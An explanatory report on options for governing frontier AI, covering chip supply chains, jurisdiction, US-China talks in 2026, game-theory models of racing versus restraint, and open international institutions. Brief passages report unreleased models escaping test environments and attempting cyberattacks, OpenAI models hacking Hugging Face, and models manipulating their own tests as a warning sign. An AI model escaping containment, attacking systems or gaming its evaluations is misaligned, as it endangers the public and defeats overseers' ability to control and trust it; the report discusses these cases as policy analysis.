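# Governing advanced AI through two-party deals, international institutions or rules at the point of deployment

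## How frontier AI is made and used, and where governments can take hold of it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers build one by running huge amounts of text, code, images and other data through a neural network and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it performs well across a wide range of tasks. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models, and people in nearly every country use them. Governments disagree about how to govern the technology. Some favour a deal between the United States and China, while others favour an institution open to all states, a pact among a limited group, or laws that apply wherever a model is sold or used. What any of these could achieve depends on where each step in making and using a model takes place and who controls it.

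### From chip to user

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for American lawmakers, lists seven groups a law could target: chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers, model developers, firms that build applications, the platforms around them, and end users. Dividing the life of an AI system into five stages is enough for questions between states.

Frontier AI depends first on compute, the processing power used to train or run a model, which comes from specialised chips. Companies such as Nvidia design these chips, and the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all of the leading ones. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford HAI, calls TSMC a single point of dependency for the whole industry. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

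The developer then trains the model by running thousands of these chips together, usually for months, first on broad data and then on narrower material that shapes the model's behaviour. Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-2, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to *Data on AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. They often rent them from cloud companies, which governments can regulate separately.

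Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without public release. Staff may have the model write software or help with research on the next one. The developer decides how long this lasts, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. Belfield noted in 2024 that, until recently, governments had learned of new frontier models only when a company announced them or chose to give notice.

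Deployment in the wider sense means making a model available for use, and how a developer does this greatly affects later control. With online access, the model stays on servers the developer controls, and customers send it requests through a website or a programming interface (an API). The developer can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. With open weights, the developer publishes the learned parameters, and anyone can copy, change and run them, but nobody can recall the copies. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 in Stanford HAI's count, developers released 45 through an API. Open weights without restrictions were the second most common form of release.

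Use is the last stage and the most dispersed. A bank may build a customer service tool on a model it accesses through an API, and its customers may never learn which model the tool uses. If the model's weights are open, the bank doesn't need a contract with the developer.

### Where the makers and users are

Researchers at American institutions contributed to 50 of those 95 models, Chinese institutions to 30 and South Korean ones to 5. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. Companies alone produced 87, led by OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11). Epoch AI picks the models on the list by hand, and "notable" is a broader category than "frontier". Training compute is more concentrated by country than the number of models. In a chart that the writer Dror Poleg draws from the same database, with data to August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all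 of the estimated training compute for frontier models.

Most of the chips made in Taiwan go to the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of all AI compute since 2022 at an estimated 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's calculation, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of their data centres are abroad, so not all of this compute is in the United States.

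China's own supply is small by comparison. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. But inside China, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute, at least by the chips' rated speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes this to a pause in Nvidia's official exports after the United States tightened its controls on one model of chip. Buyers elsewhere are short of chips too. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute and concludes that scarcity gives the United States more leverage.

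The geography of AI use is quite different. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) estimates that 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, against 31.3% in the United States, which ranked 21st. The average was 27.5% across the richer countries of the "Global North" and 15.4% across the South. The worldwide figure rose one percentage point to 18.8% in the second quarter, according to the Thai news site RYT9's September 2026 summary of Microsoft's next report. TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market* reports, citing OpenAI's chief executive, that India had 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, more than any country except the United States.

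Most of these people use products from very few firms. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* studied web traffic in the countries of the Global Partnership on AI and found that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, all American, reach essentially everyone in those countries who visits a chatbot site. The average share of the population using chatbots there rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% a year later. The method misses AI inside other software, so it probably understates use. A government can therefore have legal authority over tens of millions of users even if its country has no frontier developer, no advanced chip factory and few advanced chips.

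### One model, several governments

A government needs a legal ground to regulate a frontier model. The simplest is territory, which lets a state make law for what happens inside its borders, whoever does it. Nationality lets a state bind its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. Market access lets it set conditions for anyone who wants to sell in the country. Supply-chain control lets it restrict an input, usually by export licence, to steer what the buyer does with it. The last two rely on power over territory or nationality, but they also affect foreigners who have never entered the country.

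Suppose a company in California orders chips from Taiwan, trains a model in Texas, uses it internally for four months and then sells online access in Germany. A year later, a rival in another country is running a copy of the model.

At the chip stage, Taiwan can regulate production and exports because the factory is on its territory. The United States can regulate the chip designer because the company is American. It also claims licensing power over many advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which is where supply-chain control extends furthest beyond ordinary territorial law. The Netherlands has less control, which it exercises through ASML, whose lithography machines TSMC needs. Because none of these governments has to know anything about the model, the controls are easy to apply but blunt, since the same chip can be used to train a frontier model or forecast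 the weather. Curl and Rozenshtein associate this trade-off with upstream measures generally.

Chip controls also have gaps. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's AI compute. According to Epoch AI, US export rules also generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power outside China instead of importing chips, subject to restrictions on end use and checks against sanctions lists.

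Once training starts in Texas, the federal government and the state both have territorial power over the site, and California has the company's headquarters. American states use such powers freely. Their legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, by the count that Curl and Rozenshtein cite. Belfield says a government in this position could require notice before a run above some threshold, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, then a written case that the run is safe, then audits of the data centre. The threshold is a substitute for what a model can do, which regulators would rather act on but which often nobody knows until training is over. If the company moved the run to a data centre in the Gulf, the host state would gain territorial power, and Washington would still have power based on the company's nationality. Germany has no direct power over the run in either case.

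The legal position changes little during the four months of internal use. The model runs on American servers, and American staff use it. Germany's strongest legal basis for acting is its control over market access, but this gives it little to act on because the company has offered nothing for sale there. A market law can still cover some of this period by requiring records of earlier tests and incidents as a condition of later sale, though this works only on developers that intend to sell.

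When the company offers the model to German customers, the European Union can regulate it wherever it was made, and the EU's AI Act applies on this basis. Regulators can demand documents, impose fines or order the product off the market. Germany can separately regulate the bank or hospital that uses the model, because that business is in Germany. The United States has jurisdiction over the seller throughout and could in principle restrict the export of the service.

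The rival's copy is the hardest case. The rival may have downloaded weights the developer published, perhaps lawfully, or stolen them. It may also have trained its own model on the original's answers, which produces an imitation rather than a true copy. In each case, the rival's own government has the clearest authority. The US government can punish an American who helped, and it can try to deny the rival chips, though running a model takes far fewer of them than training one. The EU can act if the rival sells in Europe. If the rival serves only its home market, on hardware it already has, foreign governments have little legal power over it and must rely on persuasion or an agreement with the state where it operates.

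### Four kinds of arrangement

Such agreements differ in who takes part. A *bilateral deal* is an understanding or treaty between two states, in this field usually the United States and China. A *plurilateral agreement* joins a limited group, whose members either choose one another or meet an entry condition. Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, for example, only states with a certified system for regulating frontier AI could import advanced chips. A *multilateral institution* is a body or treaty open in principle to every state, such as the United Nations. Political scientists often use "multilateral" more loosely. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski 2025) adopts a classic definition that requires only three or more states coordinating on general principles, which would include many plurilateral groups.

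*Deployment-point regulation* consists of rules that apply when someone offers or uses a model in a territory, wherever the developer built it. A single government can enact these rules alone, whereas two-party deals and international institutions require agreement between states.

International arrangements on AI also differ in how firmly the participants commit themselves. In a dialogue, officials meet, exchange information and perhaps set up a channel for emergencies, but nobody promises to change anything. The talks on AI between the United States and China are of this type. A political declaration goes further, because governments agree on a text and publish it, though they do not intend it to create legal duties. The declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from general-purpose AI. A government that ignores such a text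 loses some credibility but breaks no law. According to Natorski, most of what states have agreed on AI so far is soft law of this kind.

A binding treaty creates duties under international law for the states that join it, normally after each has signed and then ratified it through its own procedures. The United States would have to pass a law, or use an existing one, before a company in California had to comply. Domestic law binds companies directly. It has effects abroad when it reaches foreign firms through the market or the supply chain, or follows a country's own firms overseas, but other governments had no say in it and have no duty to cooperate.

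Two states or a hundred can hold a dialogue, issue a declaration or sign a treaty. News reports often conflate the number of states involved with the form their cooperation takes, so a summit "agreement" on AI may turn out to be a sentence in a press statement.

### Coverage, enforceability and speed

*Coverage* is the share of the relevant developers, models and activities that an arrangement binds. That share depends on which of these is counted. For example, a rule on training in a single country might bind most of the world's frontier developers but not restrict anything users do in other countries.

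*Enforceability* is how well others can detect and penalise a breach. Both are necessary, since a large fine does not deter a company that expects nobody to notice. Detection depends on *verification*, which is how one party checks that another keeps its commitments, for example by inspecting data centres or examining records of chip sales.

*Speed* means both how long after an arrangement is proposed its obligations take effect and how long after a new danger appears the rules change. An arrangement that started quickly may still be slow to amend.

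Improving one of these measures can worsen another. For example, two states that host eight of the world's ten frontier developers might agree to admit each other's inspectors to their data centres, starting in six months. A third state, home to the other two developers, might offer to join, but only if written self-reports replaced the inspections, and its parliament would need eighteen months to ratify. If the first two states accepted and waited, the agreement would cover all ten developers, but it would start a year later and training runs would be easier to hide. If they refused, they would keep the inspections and the original start date, but two developers would remain outside the rules.

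## The case for a deal between the United States and China first

Supporters of a deal between the United States and China see it as a strength that only two governments would have to agree. The two countries have nearly all frontier training compute, so a limit on training that both enforced at home would cover most frontier developers as soon as it took effect.

Two governments can also bargain more easily than ten. Ten governments have 45 relationships to manage instead of one, and if all ten must approve the text, any of them can delay it to extract a favour. Breaches are easier to handle between two parties because the injured state knows who broke the deal and cannot leave the response to another state. Both countries have many ways to respond, from tariffs and export controls to resuming whatever they had agreed to stop.

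Even people who want a wider agreement often start with a deal between the United States and China. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower frontier development and wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Wagman (2026) explains why in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. Washington may lose its strategic advantage if American labs slow down and Chinese labs do not, and Beijing has the same worry in reverse. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, so she has experience with rules for parties that expect one another to cheat.

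The states left out are less enthusiastic. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, read this as criticism of American chip controls, or of any regime that favours a few top models over open ones. Supporters of a two-party deal can reply that others could join later, and that a country with no frontier developer gives up little when two other countries restrain theirs. This is only a partial answer, because such a country would have no say over rules that affect which models its people can get, and it becomes weaker as third countries catch up.

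### When restraint is rational

Easy bargaining helps little if either country would rather race. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each state. A small two-player game shows what this claim depends on. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

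Each state either restrains its developers or lets them race. Leadership in AI is worth 10. If both states make the same choice, they get 5 each, but if only one races, it gets all 10. Racing also risks a catastrophe that would hurt both states equally. The chance of catastrophe is zero if neither state races, 10% if one does and 15% if both do.

Suppose each state would lose 30 in the catastrophe. A state that races alone then expects 10 minus a tenth of 30, which is 7. Its rival wins nothing and bears the same risk, so it expects −3. If both race, each expects 5 minus 4.5, or 0.5. The right-hand column shows the same calculations for a loss of 60.

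| | Catastrophe costs each state 30 | Catastrophe costs each state 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 5 each | 5 each |
| One races | 7 for the racer, −3 for its rival | 4 for the racer, −6 for its rival |
| Both race | 0.5 each | −4 each |

With a loss of 30, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 7 instead of 5 if its rival shows restraint, and 0.5 instead of −3 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 0.5 each, although each would get 5 if both showed restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an article on the website China-US Focus describes AI governance between the two countries as one, with each government pursuing its own interest to the harm of both. Martin and Kelly's claim fails here, at least if the states choose only once and nobody punishes a state for racing.

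With a loss of 60, a state does better to show restraint if it expects its rival to do so (5 rather than 4), and better to race if it expects its rival to race (−4 rather than −6). The game now has two stable outcomes, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. This is called a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that competition between the United States and China looks more like a stag hunt than a race. On that account, part of the benefit of cooperating is avoiding the mistakes that come from overestimating the threat from the other side.

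If the loss is 60, a government does better by restraining than by racing only when it puts the probability that its rival will restrain, *p*, above two-thirds. This is because restraint is worth 11*p* − 6 and racing is worth 8*p* − 4. A government that thinks its rival is as likely as not to cheat should therefore race, even if it also thinks a race would be a disaster for everyone.

Larger losses make restraint easier. If the loss is above 100, a state should restrain itself even when it is certain its rival will race, because its own racing adds more danger than the prize is worth. Martin and Kelly are then fully right. Between 50 and 100, they are right about states that have enough confidence in each other. Below 50, they are wrong unless something else changes the payoffs.

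Each state's choice depends on how large its leaders believe the loss would be. In *A Theory of International AI Coordination*, a student paper with a similar model, the perceived benefits and harms of AI determine which game two states are playing. The two sides may also disagree about the loss. If Beijing puts it at 60 and Washington at 30, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing, knowing this, will race as well. Trump's public statements fit the lower figure. ABC News reports that he has repeatedly said the nation that leads on AI "wins" and has warned that regulation would help China.

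The table also treats the choice as a single event, but governments can revisit it as developers train new models, so each can retaliate directly if the other cheats. With a loss of 30, a state that cheats gets 7 instead of 5 in that round. If its rival then races for good, the cheating state gets 0.5 instead of 5 in every later round. Cheating is the better choice only if the government values each round at less than about 31% of the one before. Retaliation can therefore sustain restraint even in the prisoner's dilemma, provided that there are later rounds. It would deter little if one side could win a decisive lead in a single round.

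### A slowdown under pressure

One way to get restraint is to make racing do a country more harm than good. Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a deal of this sort in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They wrote in October 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development. Several unreleased models had recently escaped from AI companies' test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling", using trade to put pressure on China, to get a slowdown that binds both countries.

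In the game with a loss of 30, a penalty of slightly more than 2 would be enough to deter a country from racing alone, which would then bring it less than 5. If China expected the United States to notice a breach only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed 4.

Goldstein and Salib's condition about second place also matters a good deal, because a slowdown that locks in the American lead needs a larger penalty than one that leaves China room to catch up. Suppose joint restraint froze an existing American lead, so that the United States got 7 units of the prize and China got 3. China would then gain 4 by racing alone, and the necessary penalty would double. Even with a loss of 60, where restraint could otherwise hold without any penalty, China would now get 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back.

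This is awkward for some of the people most likely to support a slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI want to cooperate with China on safety, but both also say the United States must protect its lead for national security. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to keep slowing China's progress, partly through chip restrictions, but also said that Beijing's cooperation was necessary. China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Some of this criticism is routine rhetoric, but a plan to hold China back while asking it to slow down is close to the deal that Goldstein and Salib expect Beijing to refuse.

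A threat must also be credible, and recent chip policy casts doubt on this one. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) described an administration so afraid of disruption to trade that it had relaxed its chip controls. By its account, Washington got little in return, and China did not even want the chips. Nine months later, however, Roytburg listed looser chip controls among Xi Jinping's main requests for his September 2026 visit to Washington, which makes sense because China's own supply of AI chips is still small. Washington probably has something Beijing wants, but it is much less certain that Washington would risk a trade dispute over AI. At the September summit, the two governments cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and extended their trade truce by two months, according to The National's *China and US agree to tariff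 cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026).

China could also retaliate. Each country has trade leverage over the other, according to *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a 2026 prize essay from China Focus, and Beijing has export controls of its own. China's ability to retaliate makes it harder for Washington to coerce Beijing, but a mutual slowdown may require that ability. In the game, the United States is as tempted as China to race alone, so Beijing has little reason to sign unless it can punish an American breach.

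The two sides would still have to decide what to slow down. Wagman thinks a permanent speed limit is unrealistic and proposes that they agree on warning signs instead. If the signs showed dangerous capabilities approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, the two sides would slow or stop particular development steps. The signs she suggests include rapid growth in the share of AI research done by AI alone, increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their own tests, and unusual jumps in the use of computing power. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and asks only that cheating be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that each side does better by complying.

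### Exchange without bargaining

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a July 2026 Brookings Institution commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander, rejects this whole approach and argues that the talks should not be a negotiation. MacCarthy and Schonander propose that technical experts from each side's government agencies meet regularly to explain how they assess models and reduce risks, with neither country giving anything up in return. They take the term "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. In Sheehan's framework, each government adopts safety tests or holds back its developers for its own reasons, rather than only because the other has agreed to do the same, and keeps the other informed.

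The agenda would be short, starting with models that help attackers break into computer systems, models that make it easier to build or use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors serious enough to damage critical infrastructure. Experts could compare methods of *red teaming*, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses. They could also discuss how to make models do what their users intend and how to keep them inside secure environments.

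MacCarthy and Schonander would keep contentious subjects such as export controls and Chinese access to American models out of the talks. They welcome joint work on making open models safer but oppose using the talks to press China to restrict them. Nearly all Chinese models are open, they note, and Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its companies. The demand would also be odd coming from Washington, which encourages open models at home.

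Others hope for more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on America's. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, suggests a crisis-management mechanism with red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines might come eventually, once the two governments have built a minimum of trust. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, published before the September summit, urged the two countries to use the dialogue straight away to discuss a slowdown, ways to define urgent safety concerns and ways to share research.

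An exchange has the advantage of leaving almost nothing to cheat on. It requires no data centre inspections and no ratification by a legislature. For the same reason, it gives a government that wants to race no new incentive to stop, but it might change what officials believe. If American and Chinese experts compared their test results and both became more worried, their governments might move from the left-hand column of the table to the right-hand one.

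Sharing safety methods could make a race less dangerous but a slowdown harder to sustain. Suppose that the exchange halved the risk of catastrophe, to 5% when one state races and 7.5% when both do. With a loss of 60, two racing states would then expect 0.5 each instead of −4. But a lone racer would now expect 7, more than the 5 from joint restraint, so the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma. Sharing would still be worthwhile if a slowdown was never likely, and MacCarthy and Schonander plainly do not expect one soon.

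### From Geneva to Lima

The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. MacCarthy and Schonander say the delegations were mismatched, with technical experts from the United States and political and foreign policy officials from China, and that the conversation turned to politics and trade.

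The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing written after the Beijing summit of May 2026, describes the American team differently. It says the channel was the work of generalist diplomats and National Security Council staff, with technical expertise "sorely lacking". The two accounts may differ partly over what counts as technical. Chhabra, a White House director, and Center, a State Department envoy, both held technology posts, but neither post involved testing models. On either account, the participants could not have discussed model testing in detail.

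In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In mid-2026 the Asia Society described this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. MacCarthy and Schonander treat it as a model for the future. The two sides negotiated when and how to announce the policy, but neither made its restraint depend on the other's. That made the statement easy to make, since neither leader had to give up anything he wanted. It is therefore poor evidence that the two governments could agree to slow down something they both value.

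Two months later Trump took office, and the Geneva channel and the State Department post that had helped run it both ended in the transition. Supporters of a bilateral deal have to take seriously the risk that it will lapse when either government changes. The Asia Society thinks the channel was especially fragile because no agency with both technical capacity and legal authority backed it.

Unofficial contacts have lasted longer. Since October 2019, CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security. The participants have laid useful groundwork by publishing reports on terminology, but they cannot commit either government to anything.

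### The talks of 2026

Official talks returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. A few days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. Beijing presented this as a formal result of the summit, but the Asia Society noted that Washington had issued no statement of its own.

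MacCarthy and Schonander trace the renewed interest to 7 April, when Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release the model to the public. Anthropic set up a programme to help other organisations strengthen their defences but included no Chinese institution, and Amodei turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the US government also barred foreigners for a time from a related model, Claude Fable 5. These events gave Beijing reason to feel shut out as well as a reason to talk.

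Mistrust was also obvious in private. Mark Beall, who argues for a deal in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, reminded a counterpart in Beijing that the Americans and Soviets had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Before the September summit, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) predicted little agreement in *AI Safety*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi could create political space by acknowledging the risks to both countries.

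The first session of the new dialogue was held in New York in September, during trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry placed it within the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the session, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. He also said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and communication, according to 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026).

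Trump sounded much less interested. On the morning of 24 September, before meeting Xi in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Hours later, Xi stood next to him and spoke of keeping AI "always under human control".

The two governments published their results on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews reprinted the main passages in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI (2026)*.

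| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

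The passages are so similar that officials probably drafted them together, but they use different names for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The State Council wrote "AI". If the governments could not give the same account of the name they had agreed on, a more demanding text would need careful drafting.

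Neither government mentioned a slowdown, limits on development or joint testing. Neither defined what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz notes that it was unclear what would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The published passages leave open whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about a similar escape and, if so, whether it would have to do so within hours or only after an investigation.

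Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). China was more positive, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

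Bessent gave some details in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him on testing advanced models "before their release". These measures are close to what MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended in July and fall far short of a slowdown.

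Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit of 18 and 19 November. Bessent reported the best-known result on CNBC on 20 November, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Press reports of the agreement rely on his account.

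The scope of the understanding is uncertain. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (The News International, 2026) quotes Bessent as referring to "any" military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an agreement about "major" ones and adds that neither side had explained how it would work. In Lima, the leaders affirmed human *control* over the use of nuclear weapons, whereas the Shenzhen understanding refers to human *involvement*, which could mean that an officer approves each strike, or only that an officer supervises a system that chooses its own targets. The Shenzhen understanding seems to cover many more decisions than the Lima statement, but it is harder to say what would breach it.

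It is also unclear whether the exchange that both governments had promised for November took place as a separate session. Bessent had said in September that officials would discuss AI in Shenzhen, and in November that the meeting there would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count Shenzhen as the promised exchange. But Bessent afterwards described a political understanding between two presidents, which is different from specialists comparing testing methods.

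### Who would do the work

The Asia Society doubts that either government has the right people to send to a meeting of specialists. Its briefing describes an "expertise-authority gap" on each side, meaning that officials tend not to have both power and a strong understanding of frontier models.

The US government's largest group of experts in testing frontier models works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI voluntarily let CAISI test their models, but it cannot block a release. CAISI is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. The National Security Agency has far more influence, but an intelligence agency is an awkward partner for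 early talks with China. The Treasury leads the dialogue with a small staff and little experience in AI.

China divides responsibility for AI differently. The Cyberspace Administration registers generative AI services and requires security assessments, while other bodies handle industrial policy, economic planning and public security. The foreign ministry represents China abroad, but it has neither the technical capacity nor the rank to direct the rest. CAISI's nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of research institutions. Some of its members test models, but the network itself does not. If CAISI, an American agency, reached an agreement with this network, neither could promise that its government would act on it.

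The Asia Society argues that bureaucracy helps to explain why political will can fail to produce cooperation, though it does not claim that bureaucracy matters more than rivalry. The events of 2026 fit this argument fairly well. Bessent and He had the authority to strike a deal and direct access to their presidents, and within days of their meeting the two governments announced an incident channel. As of 17 November, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

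The gap is a bigger problem for a slowdown than for an exchange, because experts can compare tests without any power over companies. A pact like Wagman's would require someone in each government to recognise a warning sign in a model's behaviour and make the developer stop. The Asia Society finds no American agency that clearly decides when a model's capabilities should trigger government review before deployment, and no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risk in China.

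The two countries could start with risks that both already recognize. The September 2025 version of China's national AI safety framework lists loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The US Department of Energy and its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The Asia Society thinks these weapons may be the easiest subject for a technical exchange, because neither country wants third parties to acquire them. Cyberattacks are a more sensitive subject because the United States has complained about Chinese operations against its infrastructure.

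The Asia Society expects a process that takes at least one to two years and produces a mix of technical channels, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures rather than a single treaty. If that process began in earnest at the end of 2026 and took two years, its first results would arrive just before the next American president takes office in January 2029.

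## The case for institutions open to every country

The talks that Bessent and He opened in September 2026 involve two of the 193 members of the United Nations. Supporters of an institution open to every country think the other 191 should have a say because they share the risks. They also doubt that rules made by two powers would last, since other countries might resent or evade them, and countries that become AI powers later would not have agreed to them.

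### Why include everyone

The argument from legitimacy is that if someone uses a frontier model to break into hospital computers or help build a biological weapon, the victims may live in a country that has no frontier developer and no influence over one. The US and Chinese governments answer mainly to people at home, so they have little reason to give much weight to harm abroad.

In the game used earlier for the United States and China, each state races if it would lose 30 in a catastrophe. Suppose the rest of the world would lose another 80. A state that counted both losses would weigh a total of 110, and above 100 restraint is the better choice even if the rival races. Two governments can therefore each act in their own people's interest and still take a risk that is not worth taking for the world as a whole. A seat in an international body would let other governments object in public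 and offer something in return for restraint, though it would not force either state to count the extra 80.

Few governments have that kind of influence now. Natorski notes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most significant international work on AI governance. Still, giving every state a seat does not give all people an equal voice. In the General Assembly, Dominica, with about 70,000 inhabitants, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion, and some governments do not represent their citizens at all.

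A more practical argument is that a two-party deal can be evaded through countries outside it. Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed that no developer in either country could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. A third country with cheap electricity and enough chips could let a local company do so without breaking any promise. The two powers could threaten to cut off its chips, but they would also want help that is hard to get by threats, such as customs officers inspecting shipments closely and regulators passing on incident reports. Governments that had no part in writing the rules have less reason to provide that help. Pakistan's complaint at the Security Council suggests that resentment at being left out is real, although nobody knows how much a say in the rules would reduce it, and a government that helped write the rules could still cheat.

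A deal between two governments cannot bind a third country that builds its first frontier model in 2030. By then, that country would have a valuable programme to protect and could demand large concessions in return for joining. An open treaty lets it accept the rules earlier, when it has little to give up. But two powers could also open their deal to others, and an open institution cannot bind a country that stays out.

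### Different jobs, different members

Proposals for an international AI body differ in what the body would do. Natorski cites a 2023 review by Maas and Villalobos that mapped 47 proposals across seven possible functions, including building scientific consensus, responding to emergencies and enforcing restrictions. Not all of these functions require every country to take part.

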